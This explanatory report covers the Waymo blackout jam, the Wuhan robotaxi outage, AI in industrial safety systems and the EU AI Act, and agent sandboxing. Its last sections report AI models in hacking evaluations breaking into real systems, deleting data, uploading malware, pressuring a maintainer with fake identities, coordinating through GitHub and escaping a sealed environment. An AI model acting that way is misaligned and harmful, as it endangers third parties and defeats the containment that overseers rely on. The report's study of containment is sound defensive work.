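The city's count is more useful for judging the effect on the streets. The city recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them a Waymo car blocked a public transit vehicle, in one case for 41 minutes. SFMTA thinks these figures are too low, because staff put responding to an emergency ahead of paperwork. It also says the damage done by the cars is hard to separate from that done by the blackout. Emergency calls rose by about 40% that day, and most had nothing to do with robotaxis.

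### Why a moderate rise in requests can cause a jam

The lights had been out for about five hours before the backlog built up. Simple arithmetic shows how a fleet can cope for a long time and then seize up. The inputs below are invented, although the numbers of cars and assistants resemble Waymo's. (In reality its roughly 70 assistants served about 3,000 cars across the country, according to KQED.)

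Suppose 800 cars share 70 assistants and each answer takes 30 seconds. The assistants can then give 140 answers a minute.

If each car drives for six minutes between requests and then waits half a minute for an answer, it makes one request every 6.5 minutes. The fleet makes 800/6.5, or about 123 requests a minute, which the assistants can handle. About 60 cars are stopped at any time.

Now suppose the blackout spreads and each car drives for only three minutes between requests. With prompt answers, the fleet would make 800/3.5, or about 229, requests a minute, far more than 140. A queue forms and grows until the cars still moving make only 140 requests a minute. At one request per car every three minutes, that means 420 cars are moving and the other 380 are stopped.

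| Driving time between requests | Assistants | Cars stopped | Average stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 70 | about 60 | 30 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 70 | 100 | 43 seconds |
| 4 minutes | 70 | 240 | 1 minute 43 seconds |
| 3 minutes | 70 | 380 | 2 minutes 43 seconds |
| 3 minutes | 140 | about 115 | 30 seconds |

Halving the driving time multiplies the number of stopped cars by six. The problem starts when the driving time falls to a little over five minutes, where the fleet's requests first exceed 140 a minute. Someone watching the system just before that point would see nothing alarming.

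Doubling the staff reduces the number of stopped cars from 380 to about 115. Letting the cars handle half of the crossings without a request would reduce it to about 60, as in the first row, with no extra staff.

On real streets, unlike in this example, a stopped car can delay others. Smith was struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. An assistant who answers requests in the order they arrive may clear a car that still can't move because the car in front is waiting for its own request to be answered. Before Waymo gave its explanation, Smith suspected that poor handling of the queue of requests could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone.

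Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can now also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. In the example, the alert helps staff act before the fleet passes the five-minute point, and the marker lengthens the driving time between requests. Both changes address the cause Waymo identified. Company representatives told the supervisors that they had also improved staffing for large incidents, but gave no numbers.

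### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Three months later, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan without any blackout. Police began receiving reports of cars blocking roads at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In a video cited by Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more. Some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, according to Gioino's *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (2026).

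The doors opened, but some passengers didn't want to step out into heavy traffic. Local media reported that a few stayed inside for nearly two hours. Other vehicles rear-ended the stalled cars in several places, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). Police reported no injuries.

TechNode also reports that the emergency buttons in the cars failed and the customer hotlines were busy, but passengers' accounts differ. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes a passenger who waited ten minutes for staff, though the screen showed they would arrive in five, then pressed the button and got through within seconds. 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) describes another who pressed the button repeatedly and was cut off each time, then called the hotline more than 20 times before anyone answered.

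The police gave "system failure" as the preliminary cause and said the investigation was continuing. A customer service agent told the passenger who got through that it was a network fault. Someone in the industry told a Chinese newspaper that an unexpected event had probably triggered a safety self-check, which stopped the cars by design. By August, news reports were calling it a failure of Baidu's cloud system. These claims could all be true, since a cloud fault might cut the cars' connection and the lost connection might trigger the self-check. But FintecDaily noted that, as of early September, Baidu had published neither the specific cause nor the details of its repairs. If the cloud explanation is right, the cars had the same weakness as a dosing controller that runs in the vendor's data centre.

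Baidu suspended its Wuhan service the next day, and the Chinese authorities reacted more strongly than California's did. In late April Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that China had stopped issuing new permits for level 4 vehicles and that three agencies had called in officials from cities with robotaxis (The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, 2026). Under the reported suspension, companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new pilot projects or expand to more cities. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (The Standard, *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*). Some cities were issuing permits again by July (AutoTechInsight, *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*). Apollo Go returned to parts of Wuhan in early August, mostly in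 the suburbs.

### What a better fallback needs

The cars in San Francisco worked but lacked permission to move. One remedy is to give a car more authority to proceed without confirmation. If nobody replies within 20 seconds, for example, a rule might let it cross a dark junction at walking pace when its view is clear, and otherwise make it turn away and park. This adds risk, because the confirmation check exists to catch crossings that would hit someone. Keeping a separate safety layer that brakes for obstacles helps reduce that risk. The rule should also be stored in the car, because Waymo's blackout marker presumably has to reach the cars over a network, and Smith points out that a local power failure might also take down wireless communications.

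A car that has to wait should choose a harmless place to do so before it enters the junction. During the blackout, Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to its depots in waves. Kerb space runs out when hundreds of cars need it at once, so the company has to decide where each car goes and which to free first. Smith warns that freeing cars in a chosen order may be difficult if the software treats every car as independent.

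Spare staff matter because a blackout makes many cars send requests at once. A team sized for an ordinary Saturday will be too small, however well it is trained. According to SFCTA, the surge also slowed the emergency hotline, so the dispatchers' way of reporting stuck cars failed at the same time as the system for freeing them. A separate team for the hotline would avoid that. Since July 2026, state law has required that first responders be able to reach a human operator within 30 seconds. Waymo has opposed a similar standard for calls from passengers, arguing that it would limit flexibility as fleets grow and the cars need less help.

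Responders also need a way to move a car themselves. According to SFMTA, firefighters now try hand signals first, then talk to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the remote employee can't reposition the car, the company may release it so that a firefighter can drive it away. Most of this depends on the company answering. A release that worked without a call would be faster, but it would need protection against thieves. Keeping cars out of the area is easier for everyone, and the city already sends companies "avoid the area" messages. At a hearing in March 2026, officials asked Waymo to feed these messages directly into its software, but the company would not commit to it.

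### Fewer crashes on ordinary days

At the same hearing, Waymo said that its cars have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers in San Francisco, KQED reported. This is the company's own comparison, but if it is even roughly right, replacing the robotaxis with human drivers would mean more people badly hurt on ordinary days. A few hours of blocked junctions would have to do a great deal of harm to outweigh that. The lower crash rate is also a reason not to loosen the confirmation checks carelessly, because cars that drive less cautiously might lose some of this advantage.

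But the crash figure doesn't count delays, such as an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late. It is also a poor guide to what would happen in a major earthquake, when human drivers would struggle too, but robotaxis would all be waiting for the same 70 people. San Francisco expects such an earthquake, and would have to fight gas fires and keep evacuation routes open. The city has therefore asked the state to make robotaxi companies write emergency plans, rehearse them with local agencies and update them as their fleets grow.

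## How can power, water and industrial plants use AI without relying on it for safety?

The San Francisco robotaxis got stuck because they depended on a remote office. Power stations, refineries and chemical plants commonly avoid this kind of dependence with two separate sets of controls. One runs the plant from minute to minute. The other is used only to shut the plant down when a pressure, temperature or level crosses a limit. An AI system can help run the plant, or advise the people who do, and the shutdown equipment still works if the AI fails.

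### Where AI fits in a plant

Engineers call the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment *operational technology*. They often describe it with the Purdue model, which arranges a plant in levels, from the devices that touch the process up to the company's offices. In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries used this model to map the uses of AI in their joint guidance, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA is the US cybersecurity agency, and its main co-author was Australia's cyber security centre. Here is their map, with the waterworks added:

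| Level | Equipment | Uses of AI | At the waterworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Supplying data to train models | pH probe, lye pump |
| 1: Local controllers | Small industrial computers that each run one process | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or balance loads | Computer that sets the pump's speed |
| 2: Local supervision | Control-room screens and alarms | Early warning of equipment faults | Operator's screen |
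| 3: Site supervision | Site-wide records and scheduling | Predicting maintenance needs, advising operators | Years of pump readings |
| 4 and 5: Business networks | Office systems | Language models and agents for planning and analysis | Ordering chemicals |

Most of the AI used at levels 0 to 3 consists of predictive models, which turn sensor readings into a forecast or a warning. Large language models and agents are usually used in the offices, sometimes on data copied out of the plant. CISA thinks language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They can produce plausible falsehoods. Their developers also usually build in some randomness, so an operator who gets the right answer to a question may get a different one the next time they ask it.

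The levels are only a rough guide to danger, because an office AI agent that can log in to the control-room computer can do whatever an operator can do there.

### What the nine agencies recommend

Under the voluntary guidance, a plant's operators first consider whether they need AI at all, since an established tool may do the same job with less complexity. In its example, a fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and cut downtime by 25%. The risk the company identifies is modest: if the AI is wrong, staff may replace equipment too early.

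For an AI that only gives advice, CISA prefers that the plant push data out to it. A computer inside the plant sends readings to an outside server, and the AI works on that copy. The AI has no standing connection into the plant that a faulty model, or an intruder who takes it over, could use to send commands. Some plants enforce the one-way flow with a data diode, which has a transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other. The AI's advice then has to come back another way, usually through a person who reads it and decides what to do, and that person may still follow bad advice.

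An AI that adjusts equipment needs a connection through which it can send commands to the control system. CISA advises plants to limit this kind of control unless a human is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. The operator need not approve every adjustment. At the waterworks, the AI might change the dose by up to 5% on its own, while an operator would approve any larger change after checking the water with a separate probe.

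Human checks work badly when most alarms are false. Suppose an AI inspects 200 machines once a day, or 73,000 inspections a year. Ten machines develop a fault during the year, and the AI catches nine of them. If it raises a false alarm in 1% of inspections, operators get about 730 false alarms and nine real ones, so about one alarm in 80 is real. They will probably stop checking carefully long before the ninth real alarm. CISA therefore wants plants to compare the rate of false alarms with the rate of real faults, and warns that faulty alarms distract operators and can cause further mistakes. Operators who rely on the AI for years may also lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

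Safe operating limits work even when nobody is watching. The AI can request any dose, but the local controller passes on only values between, say, 80 and 130 parts per million. Unlike a pump that is too small to overdose the water, this limit is software, so engineers can adjust it when the river changes, but it has to be in a controller that the AI cannot reprogram. The guidance also treats such limits as a way to detect *drift*, the loss of accuracy when a plant's data no longer resemble the training data. An AI whose requests reach the upper limit every day may have drifted.

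CISA also asks plants to decide in advance when they will go back to conventional automation. The waterworks could keep its old controller running in parallel with the AI. If their doses differ by more than 20% for ten minutes, or the AI sends nothing for one minute, the old controller takes over. Until then, it has to track the current dose, or the dose may jump when it takes over. The 20% threshold is hard to choose because the AI is useful mainly when its dose differs from the old controller's for a good reason, and a tight threshold would switch it off at those times.

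All this works only if the old controller still exists. The agencies want plants' emergency procedures to cover how the AI could fail and how to bypass or replace it. Some new equipment has AI built in and may need an internet connection to work, so they suggest that buyers ask whether it can run on site without the vendor's cloud, and insist on being able to turn the AI features off. The guidance doesn't estimate how much any of these measures would reduce accidents, though engineers can calculate this for the shutdown equipment.

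### The separate system that stops the plant

A *safety instrumented system* is a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators that brings a plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a limit. At the waterworks, it could be a second pH probe downstream of the lye pump, a small logic unit, and a spring-loaded valve on the lye pipe that stays open only while it has power. If the probe reads above pH 9, the logic unit cuts the power and the spring closes the valve, which engineers call a *trip*.

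The trip acts only after the water has crossed the limit, so engineers have to set that limit well short of the point where people get hurt. Unlike the monitor in runtime assurance, the trip does not calculate doses or predict what a command will do, so it is simple enough to test thoroughly.

A trip can also shut equipment down when nothing is wrong. This causes little trouble at the waterworks, but restarting a refinery is expensive and can be dangerous. Plants therefore often install three sensors and shut down when at least two detect a dangerous condition, so that a single broken sensor can neither stop the plant nor prevent a necessary shutdown.

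The main international standard for these systems, IEC 61508, grades them by *safety integrity level* (SIL). For trips that act rarely, the level reflects how often the trip fails when the plant needs it:

| Level | Share of demands on which the trip fails |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% |

The trip's reliability depends partly on maintenance. Suppose part of the trip breaks unnoticed about once a century, and staff test it once a year. The fault then goes undiscovered for six months on average, so the trip is out of action for half a year in every hundred. It therefore fails on 0.5% of demands, which is within SIL 2. If staff test it only every three years, the figure rises to 1.5% and the same equipment falls to SIL 1.

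Each level also has rules for how engineers must design, program and check the system. A programming mistake is present from the start and causes the same failure whenever the same conditions arise, so an average breakage rate doesn't describe it.

### How often would the AI and the trip both fail?

People get hurt if the AI makes a dangerous error and the trip fails to stop it. When the two failures are independent, the frequency of this is the number of dangerous AI errors per year multiplied by the share of demands on which the trip fails:

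| Dangerous AI errors | Trip fails on | Unprotected events |
|---|---|---|
| One a year | 0.5% of demands | One in 200 years |
| One a decade | 0.5% of demands | One in 2,000 years |
| One a year | 5% of demands | One in 20 years |
| One a decade | 5% of demands | One in 200 years |

A tenfold better AI and a tenfold better trip improve the result equally, as the first and last rows show, so a company might be tempted to buy a better AI and spend less on the trip. Even at one event per plant every 200 years, a company with 200 such plants should expect about one a year.

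IEC 61508 limits this temptation. A company that treats the controller as ordinary equipment, outside the safety system, may not assume in its safety case that the controller fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. With a trip that fails on 0.5% of demands, it can therefore claim at best about one event in 2,300 years, however good the AI is. To claim more for the controller, the company has to build and check it as a safety system. By this standard, a plant relies on its AI for safety once its calculation needs the AI to make fewer than about one dangerous error in 11 years.

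The company also needs evidence for any rate it claims, such as operating experience in a similar plant. An AI that makes one dangerous error a year on average still has about a 14% chance of running for two years without one. Ruling out a rate worse than one a decade with 95% confidence takes about 30 years of operation without a dangerous error, for example ten plants for three years each. This is hard to combine with CISA's advice to keep updating AI models with new data, because a substantial update changes the controller and its earlier record no longer fully applies.

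The multiplication works only for rare demands. The standard's method for trips that rarely act covers at most one demand a year, so an AI that makes one dangerous error a year is already at the limit. If the AI made one a month, multiplying would overstate the risk, giving an accident every 17 years. The trip in the example breaks only once a century, and somebody would repair it after the first accident, so accidents could not happen much more often than once a century. For frequent demands, the standard therefore uses the safety system's own rate of dangerous failures per hour.

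Engineers must also consider every reasonably foreseeable way in which the controller can fail. The list is fairly short for a conventional dosing controller, whose output can stick high, stick low or freeze. A learned controller that runs several pumps and valves at once could combine them in ways nobody anticipated, perhaps raising the pH too fast for the trip's valve to close in time, even if the trip works as designed.

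Finally, the standard requires the controller to be independent of the safety system. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the AI's dangerous errors comes from something that also disables the trip, such as a stuck probe that both use. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, meaning one event that disables several systems at once. With one error a year, the interval between unprotected events falls from 200 years to about 67. Adding a second probe of a different type can reduce these common-cause failures, but a better valve has almost no effect on them.

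### Triton, an attack on the safety system itself

An attacker can make the controller and the trip fail together. In 2017, intruders in the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia reached its safety controllers and tried to install malware, now known as Triton, on them. The safety controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, which eventually led staff to discover the intrusion. Nobody was hurt. If the attempt had succeeded, the intruders could have disabled the trips and then used the ordinary controls to put the plant in a dangerous state.

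The 0.5% in the calculation covers worn valves and broken probes but not deliberate attempts to make the trip fail, so safety systems also need protection from sabotage. The Saudi plant's safety controllers had a physical key switch that can block changes to their programs, but staff had left it in the position that allows changes. Plants can keep the switch locked in the blocking position, put the safety controllers on a separate network, and regularly compare the controllers' programs with a copy stored elsewhere.

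An AI system with the wrong access could do the same damage without an intruder. Suppose a company gives a maintenance agent an engineer's login to update software across the site. If the login also covers the safety controllers, the agent can change the trip limits, either by mistake or because frequent shutdowns interfere with its goal. The trip then depends on the AI, contrary to the assumption in the calculation. The agent should have no login for the safety controllers, and a person should have to turn the key.

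### Can AI be part of the safety system?

Functional-safety standards, which cover equipment that has to act correctly to keep people safe, have been slow to accept AI. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults in safety software at SIL 2 and above. A 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment (such as the trip on the lye pipe), and AI tools that engineers use to design safety functions.

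A technical report describes methods but imposes no requirements. The requirements are to come in specification 22440, which companies will use together with existing safety standards, according to the project entry in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. The volume of examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. CISA notes that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial plants.

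The standards are cautious because AI is hard to test. Suppose an AI watches camera images for gas leaks and shuts the plant down when it sees one. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of leaks, engineers need about 300 test leaks without a miss. For 0.1%, they need about 3,000. The test leaks must also resemble real ones, including leaks in fog, at night and behind scaffolding, and a plant has few recordings of those. A conventional shutdown system is easier to assess, because engineers can inspect its logic and look up how often its parts fail.

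An AI monitoring camera images may detect a leak that no simple sensor is close enough to pick up. A plant can get this benefit by letting the AI trigger a shutdown but never block the conventional trip. If the AI misses a leak, the plant has the same protection as before, provided nobody has removed sensors because of the AI. If it gives a false alarm, the plant loses production and has to restart. Letting the AI veto shutdowns could save some production by preventing unnecessary ones, but every wrong veto would disable the trip when the plant needs it.

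### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act puts demanding duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, including AI safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, notes that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the rule applies only if the government has designated the operator as a "critical entity". The same AI system could therefore be high-risk at a big city's waterworks but not at a small town's.

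The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, defines a safety component as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. According to its introduction, AI intended solely for optimisation, efficiency, automation or convenience has no safety function.

The dosing controller shows how hard this is to apply. Its purpose is to set a dose, which looks like automation. But its failure can burn people, and the law firm commentary SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* stresses that dangerous consequences alone can be enough. The examples in European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), which appeared two months before the amendment, point towards a narrower reading:

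| AI system | High-risk in the draft? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in the drinking-water network | Yes | It is a safety component |
| Prediction of sewer overflows that affect drinking water | Yes | It is a safety component |
| Maintenance prediction for a gas pipeline | No | Existing safety systems work independently of it |
| Forecasts of electricity demand | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
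| Forecasts of grid imbalances | No | No direct link to the potential harm |

The European Commission excludes the imbalance forecasts even though it accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply. It also excludes AI safety components in nuclear energy production, because other law covers them. The guidelines are not binding even when final, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

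If regulators follow the draft, a company that keeps its AI separate from its safety systems, as safety engineers recommend, will often avoid the Act's high-risk duties. However, an AI exempt from those duties still determines how often the plant needs an emergency shutdown. In the earlier calculation, accidents are ten times as frequent if the AI errs once a year instead of once a decade.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, check its data, keep technical documentation, and build in automatic logs. People must be able to oversee the system and stop it safely, and the plant operator must assign competent people to that oversight. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure, and the Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. If the AI causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the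 provider must tell the authorities within two days of learning of it. Providers of infrastructure AI generally assess their own compliance, since biometric systems are currently the only uses on this high-risk list that can require an outside assessor.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the amendment postponed them:

| AI system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Safety components in critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
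| Safety components in regulated products, such as pressure equipment | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety components in machinery, through equivalent rules in machinery law | 2 August 2028 |
| Infrastructure systems that public authorities already use | 2 August 2030 |

The European Union said the delay was partly due to late technical standards. Standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

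Older systems may be exempt from the new duties for much longer. If a vendor sells one unit of an AI system before the December 2027 date, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting those duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This gives vendors a reason to put off major redesigns, including ones that would make the system safer.

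## What does isolating an AI system achieve, and how does isolation fail?

A plant can keep its shutdown equipment on a separate network, where the AI has no login. Software agents are harder to separate from the things they could damage, because they need to read files, run programs, call online services and send messages to do their tasks. Operators isolate an agent by deciding beforehand which of these actions it can take, how fast and for how long.

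### Six ways to limit a software agent

Take the agent that a company has told to cut its storage costs. The company could limit it like this:

| Measure | For the storage agent | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Separate computing environment | It runs on its own virtual machine | Damage to the company's other programs |
| Limits on outgoing traffic | It can connect only to the storage service | Harm to outsiders, leaks of company data |
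| Narrow, short-lived permissions | Its login covers one folder and expires after an hour | The reach of a mistake or a stolen login |
| Separate test and production data | It tries out its plan on a copy | Loss of real records during trial and error |
| Spending and rate limits | It can spend $50 and delete 100 files an hour | The damage done before anyone notices |
| Reversible actions | Deleted files stay recoverable for 30 days | How long the damage lasts |

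Engineers call the separate environment a *sandbox*. One kind, a container, needs less computing power but shares the core of the operating system with everything else on the machine, so one flaw in that core can expose the whole machine. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own operating system, so it has fewer shared parts that can fail. Either kind can still reveal information to the AI system inside it. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, described an agent it had put in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

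A sandbox protects the company's own computers, but it doesn't protect people outside the company if the agent can still use the internet. Protecting them requires limits on outgoing traffic. The strictest limit blocks every address except those on a short list.

Short-lived permissions limit how long a stolen login can be used. If someone steals a login at a random moment, it has half its lifetime left on average. That is 30 minutes for a login that expires after an hour, and six months for one that lasts a year.

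A login that cannot delete contracts works regardless of what the agent concludes, whereas an agent told "don't delete contracts" may misjudge which files are contracts. Such an instruction is not among the six measures. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) cautions against relying solely on prompts or on safeguards built into the model. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that US agencies led by CISA and the National Security Agency issued voluntary guidance on the same subject in October. Both sets of guidance came after several AI developers found over the summer that their test environments had leaked.

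### A boundary left open by mistake

The leaks happened mostly in tests of hacking ability. In a *capture-the-flag* challenge, a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. Developers switch off the usual safeguards against hacking during these tests to measure the most a model can do, so safety depends heavily on how well the test environment is isolated.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concerns tests built by an outside company, Irregular. The prompts told Anthropic's model, Claude, that it was in a simulation without internet access. In fact the machines were online, because the two companies had misunderstood each other about the set-up. Anthropic added a fourth incident in September:

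| Claude model | What it reached | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Third parties' systems | Break-ins, after the model could not abort its task |
| Opus 4.7 | A real company with the same name as the fictional target | Took credentials, downloaded user data, deleted records |
| Mythos 5 | PyPI, the public source of most Python software | Uploaded a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems, then used one victim's credentials to enter its database |
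| Internal research model | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | A break-in, which the model ended when it concluded that the target was real |

In July, Anthropic blamed the faulty set-up more than the models. By September, it had concluded that the models had also interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Even so, Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. A machine with no internet connection would have contained all four models, whatever they believed about their surroundings.

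The break-ins went unnoticed for months. The earliest of the first three incidents dates from April. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed an escape of its own, and found all three the next day. It notified the victims on 27 July, and the two it could reach had noticed nothing. The fourth incident, from January, did not come to light until August because the first search had missed a set of transcripts.

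Until then, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of such transcripts after the fact. The first three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, so reviewers who read a random 1% of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six. Testing the boundary directly is far more likely to reveal this kind of fault. A script that tries to reach an outside address before each run, and cancels the run if it connects, would probably have found the open connection on the first day.

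Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company has asked outside testers to run hacking tests offline by default and to verify this before every evaluation. Testers should also confirm that each challenge is solvable, because an agent given an impossible task often looks for a way around it. Prompts should tell the model to stay off the internet instead of claiming there is none, since a false claim gives the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the test.

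Anthropic also added a monitor that checks actions before they run. If the model probes the boundary or unexpectedly gets online, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In tests on the earlier incidents, the live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because it relied on the model's mistaken reasoning that nothing was real.

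Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports milder behaviour on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Claude ran commands on a server with a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form, and accessed data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic calls the impact minimal. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was treated as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

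### A boundary opened on purpose

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models in July 2026. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

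In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, although some of the actions had limited effects. It says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

The sandbox worked, and no agent tried to break into AISI's other systems. But the people at risk were outside, so an agent could harm them without breaking into those systems. The runs were also less separate than they looked, because sandboxes that can reach the same public website are connected through it. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

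The activity began on 25 July. AISI had no monitor on the evaluation itself, and its general security monitoring did not flag unusual data leaving a test machine until the morning of 28 July. Staff stopped every run within an hour of that alert.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations, and it resumed most testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Staff must now justify internet access each time. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It concedes that it had judged the open connection acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

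A follow-up study explains why instructions could not have replaced those controls. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

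Later models may need as much isolation as earlier ones, or more. AISI found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software projects more often in simulations than OpenAI's previous models had. In Anthropic's replica of a misconfigured challenge, however, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

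Other developers had similar incidents. Meta disclosed that one of its models had accessed a real organisation during an evaluation, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Google confirmed that its Gemini models had entered real companies' systems during tests. The Indian Express reported in September that there were three such companies.

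### A boundary broken from inside

A different kind of failure prompted Anthropic's search. In July 2026, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of a sealed test environment, then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts this with the case of Anthropic's models, which did not technically escape because someone had accidentally given them internet access. Checking the configuration before each run would have caught Anthropic's problem but not OpenAI's, because OpenAI's environment was configured correctly and the flaw was in the software that isolated the models.

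OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August and introduced new monitoring. Then another research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company built offline environments and set its strongest models to attack them. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. These results mean that a sandbox that contained last year's model may not contain this year's, so the tests have to be repeated with each new model.

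In November, OpenAI described its current arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company trains frontier models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

### What happens in 35 seconds

An agent that takes 20 actions a second, or 20 agents that each take one action a second, would complete 700 actions in 35 seconds. That total excludes any actions taken before someone notices the problem and gives the order to isolate the system.

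Under OpenAI's August procedures, monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning, and staff must pause the run if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). If both steps take the full 30 minutes, the agents complete 72,000 actions before the halt order and 700 after it.

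| Time until the order | Time to halt | Speed allowed | Actions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 35 seconds | 20 a second | 72,700 |
| 1 hour | None | 20 a second | 72,000 |
| 1 minute | 35 seconds | 20 a second | 1,900 |
| 1 hour | 35 seconds | 1 every 10 seconds | About 360 |
| 1 minute | 35 seconds | 1 every 10 seconds | About 10 |

A perfect stop button would prevent only about 1% of the actions in the first row. The rate limit prevents more than 99% of them before anyone has noticed a problem.

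Applying such a rate limit to every action, though, would make the agent too slow to be useful. Reading 10,000 files at one every ten seconds takes about 28 hours. It makes more sense to let the agent read files without a rate limit and to limit deletions, payments and messages to strangers.

Rate limits also do little when a single action is enough to cause harm. Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package to PyPI, where it ran on 15 systems and stayed online for about an hour until PyPI's own security systems removed it. Halting the model a second after the upload would not have removed the package. Delaying such actions helps more than limiting their rate. If the test environment had held every upload for an hour before releasing it, a person could have cancelled this one.

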